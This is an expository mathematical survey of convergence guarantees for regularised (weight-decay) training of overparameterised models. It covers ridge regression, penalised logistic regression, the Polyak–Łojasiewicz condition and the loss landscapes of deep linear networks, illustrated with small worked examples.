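# Convergence guarantees for regularised training of overparameterised models

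## Regularised training and what a convergence guarantee states

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting a long list of numbers, its weights, until the model's outputs match a set of examples. Regularised training adds a penalty on the size of the weights, so a closer fit is better only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The usual penalty, weight decay, is standard in training modern neural networks. A convergence guarantee is a theorem stating that a particular training algorithm reaches, or gets close to, a certain kind of point. Such theorems are hard to prove for neural networks because the function to minimise is not convex. It can have several valleys, and an algorithm that only moves downhill may settle in a poor one. As Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large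 Overparametrization and Initialization*, most of the existing theory avoids a further difficulty by leaving out the penalty.

### The objective and the algorithms

Write f(x; w) for the output of a model with weights w = (w₁, …, w_p) on an input x, and suppose there are n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The training loss L(w) is the average error over these examples. For numerical targets the usual error is the squared error, ½(f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)². For two-class problems with labels yᵢ = ±1 it is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ; w))), which is close to zero when the output has the right sign and is large. The regularised objective is

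F(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² = w₁² + … + w_p².

The number λ > 0 is the penalty strength, and a regularised minimiser is any w at which F takes its lowest possible value.

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, which under the squared error means L(w) = 0. It is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to interpolate. The smallest example has two weights and one data point: the output is w₁ + w₂, the target is 2, and L(w) = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 interpolates, and the one nearest the origin, (1, 1), is the minimum-norm interpolator. Setting the derivatives of F to zero gives a single regularised minimiser, w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ), which is slightly closer to the origin than (1, 1). Real networks are overparameterised on a much larger scale, and they often reach a training error near zero, as *Explicit Regularization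 via Regularizer Mirror Descent* (2022) notes.

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly steps against the gradient ∇F, the vector of partial derivatives:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇F(w_t) = (1 − ηλ)w_t − η∇L(w_t).

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. The right-hand form shows why the method is called "weight decay", since each step first shrinks all the weights by the factor 1 − ηλ and then moves to reduce the training loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces ∇L with the gradient on one random example or a small random batch, so each step takes little computation but is noisy. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) explains that shrinking the weights is equivalent to penalising their squares for SGD too. This equivalence fails for Adam, the adaptive optimiser from which many current training methods descend.

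Gradient flow is the differential equation dw/dt = −∇F(w), the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Theorists often work with it because F decreases along its path at the rate ‖∇F(w)‖², and there is no step size to control.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Explicit regularisation is a penalty added to the training objective. Implicit regularisation is the algorithm's tendency to end at some minimisers of the training loss rather than others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that the two mechanisms can lead to different solutions of the same problem.

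In the two-weight example without a penalty, the gradient of L always points along the direction (1, 1), so gradient descent never changes w₁ − w₂. It converges to (1, 1) from the origin and to (3, −1) from (2, −2). Both solutions fit the data equally well, but the first has squared norm 2 and the second has squared norm 10. Whether gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution therefore depends entirely on where it starts. More generally, in linear least squares with more weights than data points, gradient descent from the origin reaches the minimum-norm solution, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. With a penalty, every step multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηλ, so the influence of the starting point fades, though slowly when λ is small.

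Sometimes an implicit effect of training amounts to a penalty that is not in the stated objective. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied SGD with fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. They proved that, up to small fluctuations, the weights follow gradient descent on L + λR, where L is the training loss and R is large where L curves sharply. The strength λ equals the step size times the noise variance divided by the batch size. Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the weights instead of R, so a theorem about label-noise SGD does not apply to it, even though both can be described as minimising the loss plus λ times a penalty.

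### Why a minimiser exists

A guarantee that training reaches a minimiser requires that one exists. Without a penalty, the training loss may have no minimiser. The standard example is classification with a linear model, f(x; w) = w·x, on linearly separable data, where some vector v satisfies yᵢ v·xᵢ > 0 for every example. If w = sv, every term log(1 + exp(−s yᵢ v·xᵢ)) of the logistic loss tends to zero as s grows, so the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero. But each term is positive at any finite w, so the loss never equals zero. The loss has no stationary point either. Soudry and colleagues show this by taking the inner product of v with the gradient. This inner product is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient cannot be zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity.

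The penalty guarantees that a global minimiser exists if L is continuous and never negative. Any w with (λ/2)‖w‖² > L(0) has a larger objective than the zero vector, so every minimiser must lie within the ball of radius √(2L(0)/λ) around the origin. The objective is continuous, so it attains a minimum on this closed, bounded ball, and that minimum is global. For the linear logistic model L(0) = log 2, so with λ = 0.01 every regularised minimiser lies within about 11.8 of the origin. The argument doesn't require convexity or a particular depth, and it works with any finite lower bound on L. It does require the penalty to cover all the weights and L to be continuous, which can fail at zero weights when layers normalise their own inputs.

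Without a penalty, the squared error has a minimiser when the network can interpolate the data, because then the minimum is zero and some w attains it. Otherwise it may have none, even though its target values are finite. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, gave an explicit case with six data points and a network of two hidden ReLU neurons, each of which outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. No choice of the twelve weights attains the infimum of the error, and any sequence of weights whose error approaches it diverges. For the smooth sigmoid and tanh neurons, they proved that this can happen on a set of targets of positive volume, so it is not confined to exceptional targets.

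Whether a best network exists also depends on depth. In *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, Martinet and Bungert (2026) studied matching both the values and the slopes of a target function over a whole region. They showed that a best network of any fixed width always exists when there is one hidden layer. For two hidden layers, of widths 4 and 6, they constructed a target that networks can approximate to any accuracy but never match, and the weights diverge along every sequence of networks that approaches it. They conclude that methods like weight decay are "called for" if one wants an optimal deep network to exist.

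### The limit of small λ

The penalty also changes the answer, and it is natural to ask what remains of it as λ shrinks. Suppose the model can interpolate under the squared error, let v be any interpolator, and let w_λ be a regularised minimiser. Since w_λ is at least as good as v,

L(w_λ) + (λ/2)‖w_λ‖² ≤ L(v) + (λ/2)‖v‖² = (λ/2)‖v‖².

Both terms on the left are non-negative, so the training loss at w_λ is at most (λ/2)‖v‖², which tends to zero with λ. It also follows that ‖w_λ‖ ≤ ‖v‖ for every interpolator v and every λ. The minimisers therefore stay in a bounded region, and any sequence of them with λ → 0 has a convergent subsequence. By continuity, its limit has zero training loss and a norm no larger than that of any interpolator, so it is a minimum-norm interpolator.

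The argument is an old and very general one from Tikhonov regularisation. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) and Martinet and Bungert give versions of it for penalties on neural networks. If there is only one minimum-norm interpolator, the whole family w_λ converges to it. A neural network usually has several, if only because swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, and w_λ may then converge to different ones along different sequences of λ.

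Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights u by t > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight a by t does not change the function it computes, so any function the network can represent can be represented with arbitrarily large weights. The squared norm of the rescaled weights, t²‖u‖² + a²/t², is smallest when the two terms are equal. At a regularised minimiser, every neuron therefore has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm. Most interpolators violate this condition, so they do not have minimum norm.

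The logistic loss needs a different statement, since on separable data no finite weights reach zero loss and the norm of w_λ tends to infinity as λ → 0. With a single example x = 1, y = 1, the minimiser solves λw = 1/(1 + eʷ), which gives w ≈ 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and w ≈ 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. The normalised margin measures the quality of the weights' direction. It is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ; w) over the training set, after rescaling w to norm 1. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, as λ → 0, the normalised margin of the regularised minimiser tends to the largest that the architecture allows. The result covers networks in which scaling all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, which includes ReLU networks of any depth without bias terms.

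All of this concerns the minimisers of F and involves no algorithm. As Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, the small-λ limit describes a trained network only if training reached a global minimiser at positive λ. They study two-layer networks with squared activations, and could establish convergence to a global minimiser only above a certain width and under simplifying assumptions about the dynamics.

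### The parts of a guarantee

The first thing to check in a convergence theorem is whether it bounds the training loss L or the regularised objective F. A bound on L does not bound F, because it leaves the norm of the weights free. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the point (3, −1) has zero training loss, so it satisfies any bound on L, but its regularised objective is 0.05, about five times the minimum of 2λ/(2 + λ) ≈ 0.01. Conversely, a bound on F also bounds L, up to a term of order λ. If F(w) is within δ of its minimum, the inequality of the last section gives L(w) ≤ (λ/2)‖v‖² + δ for any interpolator v.

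The distinction matters in practice because many convergence proofs work by showing that the weights of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values while the training loss falls to zero. Wei and colleagues observe that these proofs do not apply once the objective includes the standard weight decay penalty. The penalty keeps pulling the weights towards the origin, so over a long run they cannot stay near their starting values.

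A result about the unpenalised loss L can also be misread as one about F. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) aims to minimise L, and by that standard ordinary weight decay fails, because SGD with a constant λ levels off above the minimum of L. The paper instead shrinks the decay along with the step size, and proves convergence to the minimiser of L in a one-dimensional quadratic example. Neither result contradicts a theorem about F. Other guarantees concern error on new data. *The role of explicit regularization in overparameterized neural networks* (Liang, 2021) shows that all local minima of certain penalised losses have small test error, but a point can have small test error without being a global minimiser of F.

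Convergence guarantees also differ in the kind of point that training is shown to reach. A stationary point has zero gradient and may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. A local minimum has the lowest value among nearby points, and a global minimum has the lowest value overall. For a convex objective these coincide, but for a neural network they need not. The penalty makes convergence to a global minimum harder to guarantee. Boursier and colleagues explain that many solutions interpolate the data but few have minimal norm, so even a small λ drastically shrinks the set of global minima. They also warn that a favourable landscape, where most regions contain a global minimum and no bad local ones, does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent ends at a global minimum.

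When λ is small, a point can count as approximately stationary even though the penalty has had no effect. A common criterion calls w ε-stationary if ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ε. At the point (3, −1) above, the gradient of F is λ(3, −1), with norm about 0.03, so the point is ε-stationary for ε = 0.05. Damian and colleagues observe that, more generally, when λ is of order ε, every local minimiser of the training loss is already ε-stationary for the penalised loss. A meaningful tolerance must therefore be smaller than λ, and they enforce this by dividing the whole objective by λ before measuring its gradient. In their setting, noise also keeps the weights fluctuating by about √λ even around a perfect solution, so the theorem guarantees only that some iterate comes within a distance γ of an ε-stationary point.

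The speed of convergence can depend on what is measured. For the unpenalised logistic loss on separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only like 1/log t for almost all datasets. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps. A theorem may also guarantee eventual convergence without giving a rate. A rate for gradient flow is in units of time, and converting it to a number of steps requires a separate argument about the step size.

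The remaining parts of a guarantee are the algorithm and the conditions. A proof for gradient flow or full gradient descent does not automatically cover SGD, still less Adam. The conditions usually concern the width of the network (the number of neurons in a layer), the data, the starting weights and λ. Damian and colleagues, for instance, assume a smooth model and starting weights very close to a point where the training loss is nearly zero. In the most favourable case they treat, the number of steps grows like ε⁻⁶ + γ⁻³, up to logarithmic factors.

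A theorem may hold for every λ > 0, only for λ below some threshold, or only in the limit λ → 0, which does not commute with the limit of infinite training time. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, fifty steps fit the data closely, but after a thousand steps the difference w₁ − w₂ is still more than a third of its starting value. If λ goes to zero while the number of steps stays fixed, the penalty has no effect in the limit, and the result depends on the starting weights just as it would without a penalty.

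## Ridge regression: a complete guarantee for a convex problem

Ridge regression is a linear model trained with the squared error and a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. Its convergence guarantee is complete: the regularised objective has exactly one minimiser, given by a formula, and gradient descent converges to it from any starting point at a known rate. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) recounts that similar methods appeared before ridge regression for integral equations and other ill-posed problems, where they are called Tikhonov regularisation.

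### The minimiser

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, with one column for each of the p weights, and let y be the vector of targets. The regularised objective is

F(w) = (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Write H = XᵀX/n. The gradient of F is zero exactly when (H + λI)w = Xᵀy/n. The eigenvalues s₁, …, s_p of H are never negative, and adding λI raises each of them by λ, so H + λI is invertible. The only solution is

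w_λ = (H + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n.

In an overparameterised model p is larger than n, while H has at most n non-zero eigenvalues. At least p − n directions are therefore free, meaning that the weights can move along them without changing any prediction on the training data. The minimiser has no component in these directions. Along an eigenvector with s_j > 0, its component is s_j/(s_j + λ) times that of the minimum-norm least-squares solution, so the penalty barely changes components with s_j much larger than λ and nearly removes those with s_j much smaller. The same factor determines the statistical bias of the estimate, for which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a formula. In a free direction the factor is zero, so the bias is as large as the true weight's component in that direction.

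The smallest example has one data point, with input (1, 0) and target 1:

F(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), with λ = 0.01.

This is the same kind of problem as the earlier example with output w₁ + w₂, but rotated so that the fit depends only on w₁. Its minimiser is (1/(1 + λ), 0), or about (0.990, 0).

### How fast gradient descent gets there

Since F is quadratic, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error w_t − w_λ by the matrix I − η(H + λI). Each step therefore multiplies the error along the eigenvector of H with eigenvalue s_j by 1 − η(s_j + λ), independently of the other eigenvectors. The error tends to zero from every starting point if and only if η is below 2/(s_max + λ), where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of H.

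With η = 0.5, the error in w₁ shrinks by a factor of 0.495 per step and the error in w₂ by 0.995. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 7 steps for w₁ and 919 for w₂. From the starting point (0, 1), ten steps bring w₁ within 0.001 of its final value, but w₂ is still 0.95. The training loss has almost settled by then, so it does not show that w₂ is still far from the minimiser.

In a free direction, each step multiplies the error by exactly 1 − ηλ, as it did for w₁ − w₂ in the earlier example, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps, however much data there is. A larger step size reduces this number only up to a stability limit that depends on s_max. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) explains that the best fixed step size makes the errors at both ends of the spectrum shrink at the same rate. In the example, this step size is 2/(1.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.96, which multiplies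 the size of both errors by about 0.98 per step, so a hundredfold reduction still takes 233 steps.

The condition number κ is the largest eigenvalue of H + λI divided by the smallest. For an overparameterised model, κ = (s_max + λ)/λ, which is 101 here. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ, while accelerated methods, which add momentum from earlier steps, need a number proportional to √κ. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) confirms both scalings numerically on two-dimensional quadratics. Momentum thus improves the dependence on the penalty from 1/λ to 1/√λ but doesn't remove it.

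Starting at the origin avoids the slow phase because the weights never acquire a component in a free direction, which is also why unpenalised gradient descent from the origin reaches the minimum-norm solution. With the penalty, the slowest-shrinking component of the error is multiplied by 1 − η(s⁺ + λ) at each step, where s⁺ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H.

With random starting weights the slow phase is unavoidable, and it can affect predictions on new data. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) studied ridge regression with Gaussian starting weights and noiseless targets from a linear rule. They proved that, for small λ, the training error becomes small after a number of steps that does not depend on λ. The error on new data stays large for a time of order 1/(ηλ) before it falls, because the new inputs have components in the free directions. This delay is an instance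 of "grokking", in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training set. In their experiments with 100 examples and 1,000 weights, at least 900 directions were free, and the delay grew as 1/λ, as predicted. Whether a similar theorem holds with noisy labels is open.

### Strong convexity and the general rate

The eigenvalue calculation works only for quadratics, but a similar guarantee holds more widely. A differentiable function F is μ-strongly convex if, for all w and v,

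F(v) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(v − w) + (μ/2)‖v − w‖².

In words, F lies above each of its tangent planes by at least a fixed quadratic. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² satisfies this with equality for μ = λ, so adding it to any convex training loss gives a λ-strongly convex objective, no matter how many directions the data leave unconstrained. F is M-smooth if its gradient changes by at most M‖v − w‖ between any w and v. For ridge regression, M = s_max + λ.

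The proof of the rate has two steps. Minimising both sides of the strong convexity inequality over v gives

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*),

where F* is the minimum of F. Smoothness guarantees that a gradient step of size 1/M lowers F by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2M). Together these show that each step multiplies the objective gap F(w) − F* by at most 1 − μ/M, which is linear convergence. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give this argument and point out that its second half never uses convexity. The bound is somewhat pessimistic. In the two-weight example it guarantees a hundredfold smaller gap after 463 steps of size 1/M, when 232 suffice in the free direction.

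The guarantee is weaker when each step uses the gradient of one random example instead of the full gradient. With a constant step size η ≤ 1/M, the expected gap falls linearly only until it reaches a level of at most ηMσ²/(2μ), where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) prove this in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* and show that decreasing step sizes give a gap of order 1/t after t steps. Without a penalty, an interpolating model has zero gradient on every example at its solution, so the noise vanishes there. The penalty leaves noise at the solution because w_λ does not fit the data exactly, and the gradients of the individual examples average to zero without each being zero.

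### Penalised logistic regression

Penalised logistic regression has no closed-form minimiser, but most of the guarantee still holds. If every input has norm at most 1, the objective is λ-strongly convex and (1 + λ)-smooth, so it has a unique finite minimiser even on separable data. Gradient descent with step size 1/(1 + λ) brings the gap below ε in O(ln(1/ε)/λ) steps.

Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, proved that on separable data, gradient descent with a constant step size of order 1/√λ needs only order ln(1/ε)/√λ steps, as it would with momentum. This requires λ to be at most of order 1/n² for a fixed margin; for larger λ, they obtain order ln(1/ε)/λ^(2/3). The objective may oscillate at first before decreasing steadily, and this oscillation is part of what makes the method fast. On a data set of two examples,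 they showed that gradient descent needs about 1/λ steps, up to logarithmic factors, with any step size for which the objective never rises.

The ridge regression objective is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere and the limit on stable step sizes does not loosen near the minimiser. In regularised logistic regression it can, because the logistic loss flattens once an example is well classified. With the single example x = 1, y = 1 and λ = 0.01, the curvature of the logistic objective is 0.26 at w = 0 but about 0.042 at the minimiser. Gradient descent is therefore stable near the minimiser for steps up to about 47, while the curvature at zero would suggest a limit below 8.

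### Four measures of closeness

The objective gap F(w) − F*, the gradient norm ‖∇F(w)‖ and the distance to the minimiser ‖w − w_λ‖ all vanish together at w_λ. Away from it they can differ greatly. For a λ-strongly convex and M-smooth objective, the following inequalities convert one into another:

- (λ/2)‖w − w_λ‖² ≤ F(w) − F* ≤ (M/2)‖w − w_λ‖²
- λ‖w − w_λ‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ M‖w − w_λ‖
- ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2M) ≤ F(w) − F* ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2λ)

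A small distance to the minimiser guarantees a small gap and a small gradient, however small λ is. The reverse bounds loosen as λ shrinks. The squared distance is at most 2/λ times the gap, and the distance is at most 1/λ times the gradient norm. To guarantee a distance below 0.1 when λ = 0.01, the gap must be below 0.00005 or the gradient norm below 0.001.

These bounds cannot be improved in general. In the two-weight example, the point (0.990, 1) is at distance 1 from the minimiser, with an objective gap of 0.005 and a gradient norm of 0.01. The bound on the squared distance is 2 × 0.005/0.01 = 1, so it is exact, and the bound from the gradient norm is exact too. At (1.990, 0), also at distance 1, the gap is 0.505 and the gradient norm is 1.01, both 101 times larger. Both measures are therefore much more sensitive to errors in the fit than to errors in free directions.

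The gap of 0.005 is about as large as the minimum of F, which is 0.00495, so the objective at (0.990, 1) is about twice its lowest value. For any model that can interpolate, the minimum is at most of order λ, so the gap is informative only when compared with λ.

Outside special cases like ridge regression, F* is unknown and nobody can compute the objective gap directly. Convex duality provides an upper bound on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Dual Coordinate Ascent Methods for Regularized Loss Minimization*, use it for penalised linear models. Let φᵢ(a) be the error on example i when the model's output is a, and let φᵢ*(u) be the largest value of ua − φᵢ(a) over all a. The dual problem assigns one variable αᵢ to each example and maximises

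D(α) = −(1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ*(−αᵢ) − (λ/2)‖(1/λn) Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ‖².

For every w and α, D(α) ≤ F(w), and the two are equal at the optimum. The duality gap F(w) − D(α) is therefore an upper bound on the objective gap, and one can compute it without knowing F*. In the two-weight example, D(α) = α − α²/2 − α²/(2λ). At (0.990, 1), a natural choice for α is the residual, which is about 0.0099. This gives D(α) = 0.00495 and F(w) = 0.00995, so the objective gap is at most 0.005. In this example the bound is exact.

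For a differentiable loss, choosing each αᵢ as minus the derivative of φᵢ at the current output makes the duality gap equal to ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2λ). This is the same certificate that strong convexity gives, and only a better choice of α can improve on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Zhang's algorithm searches for a better α by repeatedly picking a random example and maximising D over its variable. For a smooth loss, it brings the expected duality gap below ε in about (n + 1/λ) log(1/ε) updates, up to constants and a further logarithmic term. The algorithm's weights are always a combination of the training inputs, so they have no component in the free directions. For a general neural network, the largest value of the dual may lie strictly below F*, in which case the duality gap never reaches zero.

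### Conditions weaker than strong convexity

Strong convexity is too strong an assumption for neural networks. For example, suppose a model has two weights a and b, outputs their product, and has training loss ½(ab − 1)². The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit exactly, but their midpoint has loss 0.16, so the loss is not convex. Liu, Zhu and Belkin observe in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that the minimisers of an overparameterised model generally form a curved surface, like the curve ab = 1 here, and that the loss is then not convex even in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a minimiser. A penalty doesn't always reduce the surface to isolated points. In a network of linear layers, for instance, rotating the output of one layer and undoing the rotation in the next changes neither the network's output nor the norm of the weights.

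Three weaker conditions allow for many minimisers. Let S be the set of minimisers of F and dist(w, S) the distance from w to the nearest one. For some μ > 0 and all w:

- the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires ½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*);
- an error bound requires ‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ μ dist(w, S);
- quadratic growth requires F(w) − F* ≥ (μ/2) dist(w, S)².

Strong convexity implies all three with the same μ. The proof of linear convergence used strong convexity only through the PL inequality, so the rate 1 − μ/M holds for any M-smooth PL function, convex or not. PL also implies quadratic growth. Along gradient flow, √(F − F*) falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance travelled, so the path to a minimiser has length at most √(2(F(w) − F*)/μ), and the nearest minimiser is no farther away than that. Together, PL and quadratic growth give the error bound with the same constant. Conversely, an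 error bound with constant μ implies PL with constant μ²/M.

Quadratic growth alone does not guarantee that gradient descent converges to a minimiser. Karimi and colleagues give a function of one variable with slope x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1), which grows quadratically around its only minimiser, x = 0, but has zero slope at x = 2. Gradient descent started to the right of 2 with small steps converges to 2. Rebjock and Boumal (2023) proved in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* that the three conditions are equivalent near a local minimum if F is twice continuously differentiable, with an arbitrarily small loss in the constant.

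These conditions control the distance to the set of minimisers. The unpenalised loss ½(w₁ − 1)² satisfies PL with μ = 1, and gradient descent converges quickly to a point on the line w₁ = 1 determined by the starting value of w₂. Adding the penalty with λ = 0.01 leaves a single minimiser, near the line, but lowers the PL constant from 1 to 0.01. Gradient descent still fits the data quickly, then spends most of its time moving close to the line towards this minimiser. For a general loss, the penalised objective may not satisfy PL at all, since the sum of two PL functions need not be PL.

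A very small constant also makes linear convergence less useful. Karimi and colleagues recall Francis Bach's objection that, for any reasonable number of steps, the linear bound may be weaker than the ordinary 1/t bound for convex functions. PL alone also does not permit the improvement from κ to √κ that momentum brings under strong convexity.

The PL inequality makes every stationary point a global minimum, so it cannot hold everywhere for a network that has saddles or spurious local minima. Theorems about networks therefore use local versions. Liu and colleagues require the squared gradient of the unpenalised loss to be at least μ times the loss in a ball around the starting weights. The constant μ comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products of the output gradients at the training points. This proves that very wide networks can fit their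 training data, but with a penalty the argument stops applying before the weights reach a minimiser.

Local conditions can hold for penalised networks too, but not for every λ. In *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2026) proved an error bound near every stationary point of regularised deep linear networks when the hidden layers are wide enough, except at particular penalty strengths. The simplest exception is the loss (ab − λ)² + λ(a² + b²), whose only stationary point is the origin. At a = b = 0.1, the distance to the origin is 0.14 but the gradient norm is only 0.003. Along a = b, the gradient shrinks as the cube of the distance, so gradient flow approaches the origin only like 1/√t. Even where the error bound holds, it bounds the distance to the nearest stationary point of any kind, so the linear convergence that follows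 may be to a local minimum that is not global.

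## Linear networks: when a penalty helps and when it adds a bad minimum

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no non-linearity in between, so its output is W_L⋯W₁x. The product is a single matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions. Its training problem is still non-convex because the weights multiply each other. The penalised objective has no spurious local minima when the network has two layers, but with three or more, any positive penalty creates a local minimum at zero weights.

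### Two factors

The smallest case is the earlier model that outputs the product of two weights, now with a penalty:

F(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²), with 0 < λ < 1.

At a stationary point, (uv − 1)v + λu = 0 and (uv − 1)u + λv = 0. Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v, then subtracting, gives λ(u² − v²) = 0, so u and v have equal size. The only solutions are the origin and the two global minimisers u = v = ±√(1 − λ), where the output is 1 − λ. At the origin, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has eigenvalues λ + 1 and λ − 1. Since λ − 1 is negative, the origin is a saddle, and F at first falls as we move away from it along the line u = v.

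Under gradient flow, the sum u + v changes at the rate (1 − λ − uv)(u + v), so it never changes sign, and its magnitude grows near the origin. Since F never increases, the weights stay bounded and must approach one of the three stationary points. They reach the positive minimiser from every start with u + v > 0, the negative minimiser from every start with u + v < 0, and the saddle only from starts on the line u = −v.

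With the penalty, the difference u² − v² decays exactly as exp(−2λt); without it, the difference stays constant. The starting point (2, ½) fits the data perfectly, but u² − v² is 3.75 there and takes about 230 units of time to fall a hundredfold when λ = 0.01. At the minimisers the Hessian has eigenvalues 2(1 − λ) and 2λ, so the last phase of training takes time of order 1/λ, as in ridge regression.

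### Three factors

With a third weight the objective is

F(u, v, w) = ½(uvw − 1)² + (λ/2)(u² + v² + w²).

The error term expands to ½ − uvw + ½(uvw)², which has no second-order terms. The Hessian at the origin is therefore λ times the identity, and the origin is a local minimum for every λ > 0. Without a penalty, the Hessian there is zero and the origin is a saddle. With λ = 0.01, the objective is 0.5 at the origin and about 0.015 at the global minimum.

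If all three weights start at the same value x, gradient flow keeps them equal, and

dx/dt = x(x − x⁴ − λ).

For λ = 0.01, the right-hand side vanishes at 0, near 0.010 and near 0.997. Positive starting values below 0.010 shrink to zero, and larger ones converge to 0.997. All negative starting values end at zero, because equal weights cannot change sign without first reaching zero. Without the penalty, negative starting values also approach the origin, but a small disturbance would eventually let them escape, whereas with the penalty it would not.

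The region around zero grows with depth. For L equal factors, the threshold is roughly λ^(1/(L−2)), so with λ = 0.01 it is about 0.1 for four factors and 0.32 for six. The penalty strength also determines which minimum has the lower objective. With three factors, the non-zero minimum is global for λ below about 0.397. Between 0.397 and 0.472 it still exists, but the origin is lower. Above 0.472 the origin is the only stationary point.

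### Zero weights in larger networks

Without a penalty, deep linear networks have no spurious local minima. Kawaguchi proved this in 2016 for the squared error, and later work extended it to other losses. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) shows that, for any convex differentiable loss, a deep linear network has no spurious local minima if the two-layer network has none. These results rely on the loss depending only on the product of the layers. They do not apply when each layer is penalised, because the penalty also depends on how the product is split among the layers.

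Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved that the scalar pattern holds in general for networks with a single output. They allowed any data, any widths and random noise on the hidden neurons, as in dropout. With one hidden layer, zero weights are either a saddle or the global minimum. Write c for the length of the average of xy over the training data, a measure of how strongly the inputs predict the target. If both layers have penalty strength λ, zero is the global minimum exactly when c ≤ λ. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum, whatever the data. (Their objective has no factors of ½, which doubles F but leaves its minimisers and the meaning of λ unchanged.)

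They also argue that ordinary training can start inside the bad region. Standard random initialisation gives weights of size about 1/√d in a network of width d, and they estimate that the region around zero has radius (λ/c)^(1/(D−1))/d for D hidden layers. For D = 2, the radius exceeds the initial weight size when c is below λ/√d. In their experiment, ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of width 32 stayed at zero when c was small, but linear regression never did.

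This is weaker evidence of a spurious minimum than it looks. Under the paper's existence condition, when D = 2 and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, a non-zero solution requires λ ≤ 0.47c^(4/3), and dropout noise lowers this bound. If λ is below 1 and c is below λ/√d, the condition fails and zero is the global minimum, so a network that outputs zero has minimised its objective. The same doubt applies to the paper's observation that ResNet18, an image classifier, performs no better than a trivial model when the weight decay is strong enough.

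A tanh network also has the local minimum at zero, because it is nearly linear there. Some convergence proofs for deep non-linear networks have to exclude a ball around zero.

### Every stationary point of regularised matrix factorisation

For networks with many outputs, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified all the stationary points of

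‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and Y is a fixed target matrix. This is the penalised squared error of a linear network whose training inputs are orthogonal. The result puts no conditions on the widths or on Y, but it does not cover general inputs.

The proof reduces the matrix problem to scalar ones. Take all the λ_l equal to λ. Combining the gradient equations of neighbouring layers cancels the error terms and leaves W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1}, the matrix version of u² = v². All layers therefore have the same non-zero singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. These directions also line up from layer to layer, and at the two ends of the network with those of Y. If y is a singular value of Y and x is the matching singular value of each layer, the contribution of that direction to the objective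 is

(x^L − y)² + λLx².

For L = 2, the penalty lowers each singular value y of the target to max(y − λ, 0) in the best product of the layers. Chen and colleagues adapt earlier work showing that every other stationary point is a strict saddle, a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Gradient descent from random starting weights almost always escapes strict saddles, so with two layers it almost always reaches a regularised minimiser. This argument does not bound how long the escape takes.

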